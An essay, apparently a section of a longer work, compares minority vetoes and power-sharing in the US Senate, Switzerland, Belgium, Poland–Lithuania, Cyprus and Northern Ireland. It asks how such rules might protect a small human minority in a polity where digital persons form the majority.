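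Human seats would differ from Tasmania's if only humans could vote for them, because voters would then be divided along the same line as the conflict the seats were meant to address. State boundaries would protect humans much less reliably. Humans in Wyoming would lose control of its two Senate seats if 600,000 digital voters registered there, and a state that small would be the easiest to take over.

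### Switzerland's double majority

Switzerland also protects small cantons in referendums. An amendment to the constitution needs a majority of all voters and a majority of the cantons. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six half-cantons have half a vote each, for a total of 23. An amendment needs 12, so 11.5 cantonal votes are enough to defeat it.

Those 11.5 votes could come from cantons with as little as about 17% of the population. If slightly more than half the voters in each of those cantons voted no and everyone else in the country voted yes, about 9% of voters would defeat an amendment that 91% supported. In practice, the cantons overrode a popular majority about ten times between 1866 and 2020, and that majority was never much above 55%.

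The most recent of those cases was the responsible business initiative of November 2020. It would have made companies based in Switzerland liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by the firms they control abroad. It won 50.7% of the vote but only 8.5 cantons. An amendment on helping parents combine work and family failed in the same way in 2013, with 54.3% of the vote.

Like the US Senate, Switzerland's double majority protects small territories, whether or not they contain the minority that needs help. French and Italian speakers are the country's main language minorities. In 2020 Italian-speaking Ticino and most of the French-speaking cantons voted for the business initiative, as did Zurich and Bern, but small German-speaking cantons did much to defeat it. The rule also has an older connection with a religious minority. Seven Catholic cantons lost a brief civil war in 1847,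 and the constitution that followed gave them 7 of 22 cantonal votes, too few to block anything without allies.

Switzerland also requires a double majority to join a collective security organization or a supranational body such as the European Union, and to keep an urgent law without a constitutional basis in force for more than a year. Ordinary laws don't need one, so the rule affects everyday government much less than the filibuster does. It would suit a human minority that wanted to protect a few basic guarantees, but humans would still need other ways to influence ordinary laws and budgets.

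### New states and the balance over slavery

Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts saw another weakness in a fixed share. On 14 July 1787 he warned the convention that new western states would one day outnumber the old ones and "drain our wealth into the Western country". He moved that the new states together should never have more members of the House than the original states. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that there would probably never be that many new states, and that their settlers would be the delegates' grandchildren. Gerry answered that some of them would stay behind. His motion failed four states to five, with Pennsylvania divided.

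Madison also objected that, with equal votes in the Senate, every new state would make the imbalance worse. He was thinking partly of the South, which had five states to the North's eight. He expected the South's population to catch up, so that proportional seats would eventually bring the two sides close to equality.

Instead, the North grew faster and won a lasting majority in the House, while the South came to rely on the Senate, where it could match the North's votes as long as there were as many slave states as free ones. Keeping the numbers equal depended on which states Congress admitted. When Missouri applied to join with slavery in 1819, the House voted to restrict slavery there and the Senate refused. Congress ended the dispute by admitting Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state. Arkansas, a slave state, and Michigan, a free one, followed as a pair in 1836 and 1837.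 Florida and Texas joined with slavery in 1845, and Iowa and Wisconsin joined without it in 1846 and 1848, which made 15 of each.

While the balance lasted, it gave slaveholders an effective veto, though the people they enslaved had no vote in either chamber. The House voted in 1846 and again in 1847 to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the ban never passed the Senate.

The balance ended when Congress admitted California in September 1850. The gold rush had brought in settlers so quickly that California applied for statehood without the usual period as a territory, and its proposed constitution banned slavery. Congress gave the South a harsher fugitive slave law but no new slave state to match. By 1859, Minnesota and Oregon had brought the count to 18 free states and 15 slave states, though no southern state had lost a senator. The loss of parity was only one cause of the Civil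 War, but by the time the first states seceded, the South could no longer count on the Senate to protect slavery.

Article V's guarantee of equal Senate representation does not stop new states from diluting the votes of existing ones, because the existing states remain equal to one another. According to the Heritage Foundation, opponents of Senate seats for the District of Columbia cite this guarantee, but on the ground that the District is not a state. Congress can admit a state by ordinary law, and parties have used that power for their own benefit. Between November 1889 and July 1890, six western states joined and elected only Republicans as their first 12 senators. Two of those states were made by dividing Dakota Territory in half.

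A human share would be even easier to dilute. Suppose humans hold 34 of 100 seats and a law needs two-thirds of the chamber, so they have exactly enough votes to block it. If the legislature admits one digital state with two senators, a law needs 68 of 102 votes and blocking it takes 35, so the humans lose their veto even though they keep all their seats. Population requirements would not slow this process much. The Northwest Ordinance, which Congress passed the day before Gerry's motion, let a territory apply for statehood once it had 60,000 free inhabitants. Settlers took years to reach that number, but digital persons could reach it as soon as someone supplied enough computers.

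Other federations are more cautious about admitting new members. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to create a canton, and when Jura separated from Bern in the 1970s, voters in every canton approved. Australia's constitution guarantees equal Senate seats only to the original states and lets Parliament decide how many a new state receives. This can keep newcomers from gaining too much influence, but it leaves the decision to whichever majority controls Parliament at the time. When Parliament gave senators to two territories in the 1970s, Western Australia and then Queensland challenged the law, and the High Court upheld it both times.

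If the majority can freely admit new digital states, humans would need more than a fixed number of seats. The constitution would have to either guarantee humans a fixed fraction of the chamber's seats or require human consent before any new state could join.

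## How does power-sharing work in Belgium, and what conditions does it depend on?

Belgium protects its two main language groups directly, whereas equal seats in a senate protect a territory, whoever lives there. Roughly 60% of Belgians speak Dutch and almost 40% speak French, so a united Dutch-speaking majority could outvote French speakers on everything. Since 1970 Parliament has adopted several rules to prevent that.

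### The federal rules

According to the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* (2025), an English translation of the constitution, Article 43 divides the House of Representatives into a Dutch and a French language group. The Senate has the same division. Article 67 gives it 60 members, with 35 in the Dutch group, 24 in the French group, and one from the small German-speaking Community who belongs to neither.

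The groups matter most for "special laws", which set out the powers and organization of Belgium's regions and language communities. Under Article 4, a special law passes only if, in each house, most members of each group are present, most votes cast in each group are in favor, and the two groups' yes votes add up to at least two-thirds of all votes cast.

If all 60 senators voted, 21 could block a bill under a plain two-thirds rule. Under Article 4, 12 of the 24 French-speaking senators can block one, because a tie within the group is not a majority. Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, calls this an "effective minority veto". Dutch-speaking senators have the same power but need it less.

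Article 99 limits the cabinet to 15 ministers and requires equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. Lijphart notes that Belgian governments already had roughly equal numbers before this became a formal rule in 1970. The rule favors French speakers only modestly, giving them about one and a half times as many ministers per head as Dutch speakers. If humans were one person in a thousand, the same rule would give them 999 times as many ministers per head as digital persons.

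The rule also does not specify whom the ministers must represent. From 2014 to 2018, all the French-speaking ministers came from one party, the liberal MR, which held only 20 of the 63 French-speaking seats in the House. A digital majority could satisfy a similar rule by appointing humans who agreed with it, unless the other human representatives had to approve them.

Article 54 lets a language group ring an "alarm bell" if it thinks an ordinary bill could gravely damage relations between the communities. It works like this:

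1. At least three-quarters of the group's members in one house sign a motion giving their reasons, before the final vote on the bill.
2. The house suspends work on the bill and sends the motion to the cabinet.
3. The cabinet has 30 days to give its opinion.
4. The house then votes on that opinion, or on the bill with any amendments.

A group can do this only once for each bill, and never for budgets or special laws. French-speaking members appear to have used the alarm bell only twice. They objected in 1985 to a bill about a university college in Limburg, and in 2010 to splitting Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, a constituency in which French speakers in the Flemish suburbs could vote for Brussels politicians. The government had already resigned over the 2010 dispute, and an election soon followed.

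The alarm bell only delays a bill, because the majority can pass it unchanged after the cabinet has given its opinion. The procedure is useful to French speakers because they hold half the cabinet posts and Belgian ministers normally decide by consensus. If humans had an alarm bell but no ministers, they would get little more than a 30-day wait. Budgets are also exempt from the procedure, which would be a serious gap for people who lived on payments from the state.

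### Brussels reverses the roles

Dutch speakers are the minority in the Brussels region, which has its own parliament and government. They hold 17 of the parliament's 89 seats, and French speakers hold the other 72. Swissinfo's *Izquierda y derecha alcanzan un acuerdo para gobernar la región de Bruselas* explains that a government needs a majority in both language groups. Nine Dutch-speaking members, about a tenth of the parliament, can therefore keep any government from taking office.

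The Brussels cabinet also follows the federal model. According to The Brussels Times' *White smoke*, it has a minister-president, usually a French speaker, two ministers from each language group, and three junior ministers, at least one of whom must speak Dutch. In practice, the cabinet has five French speakers and three Dutch speakers.

Each group is therefore a minority somewhere it cares about. If Dutch-speaking parties tried to abolish equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers in the federal cabinet, they would find it hard to defend their own guaranteed posts in Brussels. Few other countries have such a neat exchange, because it depends on Brussels being a mostly French-speaking city surrounded by Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region.

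### What a very small group gets

Belgium's German speakers are a closer match for a human minority. The German-speaking Community has about 80,000 people, less than 1% of the population. It has its own parliament but very little power in the federal institutions.

No cabinet post is reserved for a German speaker. The German-speaking senator belongs to neither language group, so cannot help trigger the alarm-bell procedure. On a literal reading of Article 4, the senator's vote for a special law doesn't count toward the required two-thirds, because only yes votes from the two groups do. Articles 115 and 118 require a special law to reorganize the Flemish or French Community's parliament, but an ordinary law is enough to reorganize the German-speaking Community's.

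German speakers may lose their Senate seat as well. In June 2025 the federal coalition agreed to abolish the Senate, which is expected to happen in 2029 if every vote succeeds, according to Cumhuriyet's *Belçika’da sistem değişiyor*. Supporters of abolition say the Senate costs too much for the little it still does.

Amending the constitution normally requires an election between the decision to revise an article and the revision itself. To avoid the election, the coalition is amending Article 195, which governs amendments, as Parliament first did in 2011. This change needs two-thirds of the votes in both houses, but Lijphart points out that constitutional amendments, unlike special laws, don't need a majority in each language group.

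The difference mattered on 3 April 2026, when the Senate voted on the change to Article 195. BX1's *Suppression du Sénat* reports that the change needed 29 votes and the mainstream parties had only 28, so it passed with one vote from Vlaams Belang, a far-right Flemish party. Only four French-speaking senators voted for it. Many others abstained, which lowered the threshold because the rule requires two-thirds of votes cast. Two-thirds of the full Senate would have been 40. The German-speaking senator, Liesa Scholzen, voted against.

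The French speakers' veto has a weak point because the rules on special laws and equal numbers of ministers are part of the constitution, which Parliament could amend without a majority of French speakers. If all 60 senators voted and the Dutch speakers were united, they would need only five more votes to pass an amendment in the Senate. French speakers are numerous enough to block an amendment if they vote together, but German speakers could never block one alone.

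The House approved the change on 2 July by 96 votes to 16, with 10 abstentions, according to BX1's *La Chambre approuve la révision de l’article 195 de la Constitution*. Luc Frank, the only German-speaking member, abstained. His seat depends on election results in the province of Liège. MR and Les Engagés, the two French-speaking parties in the coalition, want German speakers to have a guaranteed federal seat before the Senate is abolished. The prime minister, Bart De Wever, promised in June to find a solution later, according to BRF's *Garantierte Vertretung*.

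As of October 2026, the Senate still exists. Valérie De Bue, an MR senator, told BX1 in May that abolition would take about eight votes in all. The coalition has agreed not to rely on Vlaams Belang or the far-left PTB for its two-thirds majority. The opposition Socialists want to replace the Senate with a citizens' assembly and add a right to abortion to the constitution. German speakers may well keep a seat, but only because larger parties have taken up their cause.

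### The cost of needing agreement

Belgium often takes a long time to form a federal government. Anadolu Ajansı's *Brüksel'de 600 günü geçen krizin ardından bölgesel hükümet kuruldu* lists 107 days after the 1979 election, 148 in 1988, 194 in 2007, 541 in 2010–11 and 236 after the 2024 election. It also gives 652 days for 2019, but that count seems to start with the previous government's resignation in December 2018. Forming a government took about 16 months from the May 2019 election.

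Caretaker ministers stay in office while the parties negotiate a new federal government, and the regions and communities continue to govern themselves. Language divisions only partly explain why these negotiations take so long. The Netherlands, which has many parties but no rule about language groups, took 299 days to form a government in 2021–22. Language was central to Belgium's 2010–11 negotiations, however, because the parties had to agree on splitting Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde and on which federal powers to move to the regions and communities.

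The Brussels deadlock after the June 2024 election had more to do with the double majority. Anders, a Dutch-speaking liberal party, would not join a government without the Flemish nationalist N-VA, and the French-speaking Socialists would not govern with N-VA. This dispute over a party with two of the 89 seats helped leave a region of 1.2 million people without a full government for 20 months. The region was in a financial crisis, but its caretaker government had limited authority over the budget.

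The deadlock over forming a coalition ended on 12 February 2026, after 613 days. The Brussels Times' *Metro 3, Good Move & balanced budget* reports that Anders dropped its condition about N-VA. The budget deficit was also almost 25% lower than expected, which helped to bring Anders and the Socialists back to negotiations. The same seven parties had already failed three times to form a coalition.

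The parties in the Brussels government together hold 55 seats, 46 French-speaking and nine Dutch-speaking. Nine is the minimum for a majority of the 17 Dutch-speaking seats, and four parties share them, so any one of the four could end that majority by leaving. The government is at least functioning. *Le gouvernement bruxellois parvient à un accord sur le budget régional* (Joinau, 2026) reports that it agreed its 2027 budget in early October.

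If human representatives had to approve every government, a few of them could hold out in the same way. A 613-day deadlock would feel far longer to fast digital minds, so they would have a strong reason to abolish any rule that caused one.

### Lijphart's favorable conditions

In *Power-Sharing in South Africa* (1985), Lijphart listed nine conditions that make power-sharing more likely to succeed, though he treated none as strictly necessary. He considered the first, that no group has a majority, especially important because a group that can win every vote by itself has little reason to share power.

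| Condition | Belgium | Humans as one person in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| No group has a majority | No: about 60% speak Dutch | No, if digital persons act as one group |
| Groups are similar in size | Roughly, for the two largest | No |
| There are only a few groups | Yes | Unclear: digital persons might form many |
| The groups face a common outside threat | Not much today | Possible |
| People are also loyal to the whole country | Yes, but less so among Flemish nationalists | Unknown |
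| The groups are about equally well off | Flanders is richer, but not vastly | Unlikely: their incomes and needs would differ greatly |
| Each group has its own territory | Mostly, except in Brussels | Possible for humans |
| The population is small | Yes, about 12 million | No |
| Leaders have a tradition of compromise | Yes | Not between humans and digital persons |

Belgium's power-sharing has lasted more than half a century, even though the country fails the most important test. One reason is that Dutch speakers have seldom acted as a single bloc. Belgium's older divisions were between Catholics, socialists and liberals, and Dutch-speaking parties still disagree about taxes, welfare and how much independence Flanders should have. French speakers are also so numerous that governing against all of them would be very difficult.

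Similar divisions among digital persons might not help humans. If digital persons split into three equal parties, which would satisfy the first condition, any two could govern without human votes. French speakers, with 40% of the population, would be useful partners in most coalitions, but humans, with 0.1%, would hardly ever be needed.

Humans could meet the condition about territory by living in the same area, and they and digital persons might fear the same hostile foreign state. Both would make cooperation easier, but neither would give a digital majority much reason to offer humans half the cabinet.

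### Should politicians need votes from other groups?

The American political scientist Donald Horowitz thinks power-sharing starts too late, after politicians have won office by appealing to their own group. In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) and *A Democratic South Africa?* (1991), he argues that these politicians have little reason to compromise, because a leader who makes a concession can lose votes to a rival from the same group who calls it a betrayal. Lijphart expects leaders to cooperate because they see the danger of conflict, but Horowitz doubts that good intentions can survive this competition for votes. He would rather change what politicians need to do to win.

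His remedy is to make politicians depend on votes from other groups. One way is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates and the one with the fewest votes drops out each round until someone has a majority. Suppose two digital candidates have 45 and 43 votes, and a human candidate has 12. When the human drops out, the second choices of those 12 voters decide the winner. Both digital candidates therefore have a reason to promise humans something before the election, and the winner has a reason to keep that promise to win the next one.

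Belgium's main parties split by language from the late 1960s, and most voters in Flanders or Wallonia can't vote for a party from the other language group. A Flemish politician can therefore gain votes by attacking French speakers and lose almost none, which is the kind of incentive Horowitz worries about. In 2007 the Pavia Group of Belgian academics proposed electing 15 of the 150 members of the House from a single nationwide constituency, so that some politicians would have to campaign in both languages. Parliament has not adopted the idea.

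Stojanović (2019), in *Democracy, ethnoicracy and consociational demoicracy*, argues that power-sharing tends to harden the divisions it is meant to manage, citing the long delays in forming governments in Belgium and Bosnia. He contrasts Belgium with Switzerland, where the national parties operate in several languages and the whole country votes together in referendums. He thinks this helped the Swiss develop a common political identity. But it's hard to tell how much the institutions contributed. Switzerland's parties may have stayed united because language divided the Swiss less in the first place. Belgium's language dispute has also been remarkably peaceful, despite the delays in forming governments.

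Lijphart's main reply to Horowitz is that power-sharing creates its own incentives to compromise, because under proportional representation a party that wants to be in government usually needs coalition partners. He also objects that the alternative vote can leave a minority choosing between moderate members of the majority, when most minorities want representatives of their own. Few divided countries have tried the alternative vote, and he finds the evidence for it weak.

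John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, political scientists best known for their work on Northern Ireland, add that candidates in districts where almost everyone belongs to one group don't need votes from other groups. They also argue that a system designed to elect moderates may exclude hardliners who can wreck a settlement, and that a share of power can give those hardliners a reason to moderate.

The evidence from Brussels partly supports both sides. The wish to govern eventually led seven parties to form a coalition, as Lijphart would expect, but for 20 months parties had more to gain from refusing to join one.

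Neither mechanism would help a tiny human minority much. In a district of 100,000 voters, 100 humans could decide the result only if the two leading digital candidates were within about 100 votes of each other. A party seeking coalition partners would also have little use for a group with one seat in a thousand.

Horowitz also favored a different rule, which could work for a much smaller group. Nigeria's 1979 constitution required a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in at least two-thirds of the states, so no candidate could win with the support of one region alone. A similar rule could require the head of government to win a quarter of the human vote. Every serious candidate would then need human support, even if humans were one voter in a million. However, the state would have to count human votes separately, and humans could block every digital candidate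 by voting only for human candidates. The constitution would need a way to resolve that deadlock, and a digital majority would probably want a simple majority vote.

### What French speakers can do in return

Besides having legal protection, French speakers can refuse to join a federal coalition, hold up reforms that Flemish parties want, and make Brussels difficult to govern. If Flanders became independent, it would also probably lose Brussels, which most Flemish nationalists who want independence regard as a historically Flemish city. Dutch speakers therefore have practical reasons to keep the bargain, even when they have enough votes to break part of it.

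Humans could try to copy the exchange by governing a territory where digital persons were the minority. But digital persons might be able to move to a computer elsewhere within minutes, so threatening their position in that territory would give humans little influence over the rest of the country. Belgium's rules protect a minority of about 40% that can retaliate if the majority breaks the rules, while a tiny human minority could not count on being able to retaliate.

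## When does a minority veto protect, and when does it bring a constitution down?

A minority too small to retaliate could ask for a veto that does not depend on its numbers. Several constitutions have included such a veto, with very different results.

### Calhoun's argument

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice president, made the best-known case for a minority veto. He set it out in *A Disquisition on Government* and *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, both published after his death in 1850.

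Calhoun argued that elections let voters control the people who govern them, but because voters have different interests, the majority in practice governs the minority. He expected a majority to abuse this power as surely as any tyrant would (Rice, 1991, *John C. Calhoun*). If 60 voters out of 100 can tax everyone equally and spend the money on themselves, they profit from every tax increase. A written constitution might forbid this, but the majority would also choose the officials who interpret it.

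Calhoun's remedy was the "concurrent majority", in which each major interest would decide separately and a law would need the agreement of all of them. He answered the objection that nothing would ever pass by arguing that people who need a government will compromise to have one, just as twelve jurors who must agree usually reach a verdict.

The minority Calhoun had in mind was the South, as Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* notes, and he most wanted to protect slavery, which he had called "a positive good" in 1837. He also proposed that North and South each have a president with a veto. *The Politics of a Cast-Iron Man* (Tamóc, 1993) describes this dual executive as a barrier against the sectional conflict that Calhoun feared would break up the Union.

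Enslaved people made up about 58% of South Carolina's population in 1850, and they would have had no say in the state's veto. Calhoun was right that a majority can exploit a minority, but his remedy would have helped one minority keep exploiting other people. A human veto over every law could do similar harm by letting humans stop digital persons from gaining the right to leave the companies that own their computers.

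### Four choices in designing a veto

Anyone drafting a minority veto has to decide who can use it, on which subjects, whether it delays a law or blocks it permanently, and who judges whether a group has misused it.

McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, calls a veto restrictive if the constitution lists the subjects it covers, and permissive if a group can use it on anything. North Macedonia's veto is restrictive and covers language, education, symbols, local finance and a few other subjects. Slovenia's is narrower, since the Italian and Hungarian members of parliament can block only laws that exclusively concern their communities' rights. Belgium's alarm bell is permissive, but it only delays a bill. Few countries let anyone judge whether a veto has been misused, though Bosnia sends some disputes to its constitutional court, which upheld four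 of the nine vetoes it considered between 1996 and 2013.

Three well-known vetoes differed on nearly all of these points:

| | Poland–Lithuania | Cyprus, 1960 | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Any one deputy | A majority of either community's members; on some subjects, the president or vice-president | Any 30 members, who must now come from at least two parties |
| Subjects | Everything | Taxes, elections and municipalities; foreign affairs, defense and security | Almost anything the Assembly votes on |
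| Effect | Ended the session and canceled its laws | Killed the measure | The measure needs support from both communities |
| Who judged misuse | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, in practice |

Lijphart expected groups to use their vetoes sparingly, because other groups could retaliate with their own and a deadlock would hurt everyone. *Mutual veto and power-sharing* (Ram and Strøm, 2014) found that such vetoes are fairly rare worldwide, so much of the argument about whether he was right relies on a few cases.

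### Poland–Lithuania's liberum veto

The Commonwealth of Poland and Lithuania gave a veto to every member of its parliament, the Sejm. Only nobles, at most about a tenth of the population, could choose deputies. The nobles regarded one another as equals, so in theory the Sejm could act only if no deputy objected. It also treated all the laws of a session as one package, so an objection to a single clause could cancel them all.

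For a long time, clearly outnumbered deputies in the Sejm usually gave way. Then in 1652 Władysław Siciński, a Lithuanian deputy, refused to let a session run past its six-week limit, and it ended without passing any laws. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its time ran out. In 1688 the Sejm collapsed before it had elected its speaker.

About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of them passed nothing, mostly because of the veto. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. The Sejm had capped the army at 24,000 men in 1717 and repeatedly failed to agree on enlarging it. Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740.

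The veto was supposed to protect nobles from the king and from one another, but rich magnates paid deputies to use it against their rivals, and foreign governments paid deputies to break up sessions. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the Polish constitution as it was, and four years later Russia pressed the Sejm to make the veto permanent.

Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority vote. A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Weak kings and strong neighbors contributed to the collapse, but the veto had kept the Commonwealth from preparing for it.

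Poland survived for more than two centuries under a rule of unanimity, which Calhoun cited as proof that even such a rule could work. But the record looks much worse for the years when deputies did not give way. Humans should avoid any veto that one representative can use alone. If each of 34 human members had such a veto, a digital company that disliked a new tax would need to bribe only one of them. If a veto required 23 of the 34, a bribe would be much less likely to work, and one stubborn member could not stop the government.

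### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960 under a constitution that few Cypriots had wanted. Greek Cypriots, who made up nearly four-fifths of the population, had mostly hoped for union with Greece. Turkish Cypriots were about 18%, and many favored partition. Greece and Turkey negotiated the outline of a compromise in Zurich in 1959, and Britain and the two communities' leaders then accepted it in London.

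Turkish Cypriots received 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, three of the ten ministries and 30% of civil service jobs. They also elected the vice-president, who, like the Greek Cypriot president, could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defense and security. Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed a majority of each community's voting members, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported.

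The first deadlock came within months. The colonial tax laws were due to expire at the end of 1960, and the House extended them until March 1961. The Turkish Cypriot members then refused to renew them on the terms the Greek Cypriots offered. Their main complaint was that the government was slow to fill 30% of civil service jobs with Turkish Cypriots, and the tax vote was their best means of pressing it to do so. The president, Archbishop Makarios, told officials to go on collecting taxes anyway. When the House failed again to pass an income tax in December, Greek Cypriots used their communal chamber, a separate body that ran their schools and religious affairs, to tax their own community.

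In October 1961 the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, vetoed a plan for an army of mixed units because he wanted separate Greek and Turkish ones. Makarios then gave up on creating an army, and both communities built up secret militias. The constitution also promised separate Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns, which Greek Cypriots saw as a step toward partition. In April 1963 the constitutional court, under its neutral president, the German lawyer Ernst Forsthoff, struck down both sides' attempts to settle the municipalities dispute alone, and Forsthoff resigned the following month.

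On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the separate majorities and the president's and vice-president's vetoes, merged the municipalities, and reduced the Turkish Cypriot share of civil service jobs to match their share of the population. Turkey rejected them on 16 December. Five days later, a confrontation with Greek Cypriot police in Nicosia left two Turkish Cypriots dead, and fighting spread. The fighting killed about 364 Turkish Cypriots and 174 Greek Cypriots by the following summer, and some 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled their homes.

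The two communities explain the collapse differently. Greek Cypriots usually say that foreign governments imposed an unworkable constitution that let 18% of the people paralyze the state. In their account, Turkish Cypriot leaders blocked taxes to win other demands, then walked out of the government to prepare for partition. Turkish Cypriots say that the majority never meant to honor the agreement and that violence drove them from their posts. They point to the Akritas plan, a secret Greek Cypriot document that described how to remove the constitution's guarantees, suppress any resistance quickly and open the way to union with Greece.

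Each account explains part of what happened. The Turkish Cypriots used the tax veto to win concessions on other subjects, but they were demanding things the constitution had already promised them.

Greek Cypriots then ran the republic alone. In 1964 their judges accepted this as a matter of necessity, reasoning that the absence of one community could not be allowed to stop the state from functioning. When Turkish Cypriot members asked to return to the House in 1965, the House's president told them they would have to accept the end of separate majorities. Turkish Cypriots had used their veto to block taxes in 1961, but it did not protect them once the majority was willing to govern without them.

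The settlement also included a Treaty of Guarantee, under which Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to uphold the constitution. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only to restore the arrangements of 1960. In July 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup that overthrew Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty, but did not restore the constitution. It occupied more than a third of the island, which has been divided ever since.

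If humans blocked taxes in a mostly digital state, the majority might govern without them, as the Greek Cypriots did without the Turkish Cypriots. A state with a human majority could promise to intervene, but it would have its own reasons for doing so, and the human minority could lose control of the outcome.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland adopted power-sharing in 1998, after thirty years of conflict between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of its Assembly, often called Stormont, register as unionist, nationalist or other. If 30 members sign a petition of concern against a measure, the measure needs either a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, or 60% of all votes and at least 40% in each of those two groups.

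Members submitted seven petitions between 1998 and 2003, 33 from 2007 to 2011 and, by McCulloch's count, 118 in the 2011–16 term. Counting petitions exaggerates the increase, because members can submit a separate one against each amendment to a bill. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) submitted 46 on a single welfare bill, and the 118 petitions concerned 33 topics.

The DUP had 38 of the 108 seats, so it was the only party that could use the veto alone. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, whose total is slightly lower, found that DUP members signed 86 petitions, 82 of them without any other party. The two main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, signed 29 each.

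Parties also used petitions to protect their own members. According to the Assembly's standards commissioner, five members had been found guilty of misconduct since September 2012. Petitions blocked any penalty for three of them.

In the best-known misuse, the DUP vetoed five motions to allow same-sex marriage, including one that won a majority of 53 to 52 in November 2015. One DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities. If so, that was a poor reason to use a veto that exists to protect one community from the other. The UK Parliament legalized same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland while the Assembly was suspended, with effect from January 2020.

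McCulloch nevertheless found that about 70% of the topics in 2011–16 were ones a restrictive veto might have covered, such as flags and Irish-language schooling. Another 12% were equality questions that did not divide the communities as such, and 18% looked partisan. The Assembly also kept legislating. The Detail cites research by the law lecturer Alex Schwartz, who found the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto.

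The original agreement included a check on misuse that the Assembly did not apply. According to *Implementing the ‘Petition of Concern’* (2018), a briefing by the Belfast human rights group CAJ, a special committee should have examined each petition against equality and human rights standards. The Assembly's rules largely prevented this.

A higher threshold made more difference. In 2017 the Assembly shrank from 108 seats to 90 but still required 30 signatures, and the DUP could no longer submit a petition alone. The parties agreed on further reforms in 2020, which the UK Parliament enacted in 2022. A petition now needs members of at least two parties, and it starts a 14-day period for considering reports on equality and human rights. The parties also promised to give reasons and to use petitions only as a last resort.

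*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) reports that members of the Northern Ireland Assembly submitted no petitions of concern between January 2020 and January 2022. That is encouraging, although the Assembly did not function for most of the three years before that period or the two years after it.

That restraint ended in January 2026, when three unionist parties used a petition to defeat a motion calling for Northern Ireland to have observer status in the European Parliament. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* describes the petition as the first to succeed since 2015. The motion had no legal force, and the parties had agreed in 2020 not to use petitions on such motions, but the Assembly had never written that agreement into its rules. The DUP's leader, Gavin Robinson, defended the veto by arguing that the motion would edge Northern Ireland away from the United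 Kingdom.

In June unionists used another petition, this time against raising the age of criminal responsibility. The SDLP's *O'Toole: Assembly MACR farce* (2026) called that an abuse too. Four draft rules to apply the reforms were awaiting a cross-community vote in November, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*. The paragraph that would let a petition include a statement of reasons is optional.

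The petition is also one of the weaker vetoes at Stormont. Any three cabinet ministers can demand a cross-community vote on many important decisions, and CAJ (2023) found that they were doing so more often. The largest unionist or nationalist party can bring down the government by resigning, as Sinn Féin did in 2017 and the DUP did in 2022. The Irish Times' *‘It’s a mess’* (2026) calculates that Northern Ireland has had no devolved government for five of the past ten years. The Irish Times' *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a second DUP politician urged the party to resign again, to force out the Sinn Féin first minister.

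Reformers disagree about where to start. *Stormont* (Gould, 2026) reports that the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, wants to end any single party's power to collapse the Assembly. The SDLP would begin with smaller changes, including limits on the veto inside the cabinet. Its Assembly leader, Matthew O'Toole, warned MPs that if the Assembly passed no budget by the end of July, civil servants could authorize only 95% of the previous year's spending, and that the cut would extend to benefits (Northern Ireland Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). People who live on public payments can lose money when a veto holds up the budget, even if their own representatives used the veto.

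### How much should a veto cover?

Most scholars who study these vetoes want to limit them to a short list of subjects, so that a group can block less. McCulloch disagrees, because a list reflects what mattered to the strongest parties when they wrote the constitution and can leave out something that later becomes vital. Her example is the A5, a road scheme that would better connect Derry and Dublin. A list of cultural subjects would not include roads, but this one mattered to nationalists for reasons beyond transport.

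She would let groups use a veto on any subject, but require more signatures, preferably from more than one party, and a public explanation of the harm they expect. Northern Ireland's experience since 2017 partly supports her on signatures. A two-party rule prevents a single party from using the veto for its own ends, but it is easy to satisfy when several parties from the same community agree. *Veto power and power-sharing* (2019) offers some further support from Burundi, where a broad veto did not by itself lead to abuse between 2000 and 2018.

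McCulloch suggests that Cyprus collapsed because its minority veto covered too few subjects. The tax deadlock partly fits her explanation, because Turkish Cypriots had no veto over how the government filled civil service jobs and so used the one they had over taxes. But taxes fund everything else the state does, so even a veto limited to a few subjects let the minority threaten the whole state if taxes were among them. Makarios aimed his amendments at those powers. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found a similar pattern in 21 established democracies, where institutions were more likely to be weakened or abolished if they put tighter constraints on lawmaking and the formation of governments.

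An independent umpire could make a broad veto less threatening. *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring* (Levy and O’Flynn, 2024) proposes a permanent body that would strike down unjustified vetoes. It would use the kind of test courts apply when rights conflict, weighing the harm to the minority against the harm the veto does to everyone else. Digital persons would probably accept a veto more readily if they could appeal against it. Humans would want to know who appointed the umpire, since a body chosen by the digital majority could decide that no human veto was ever justified.

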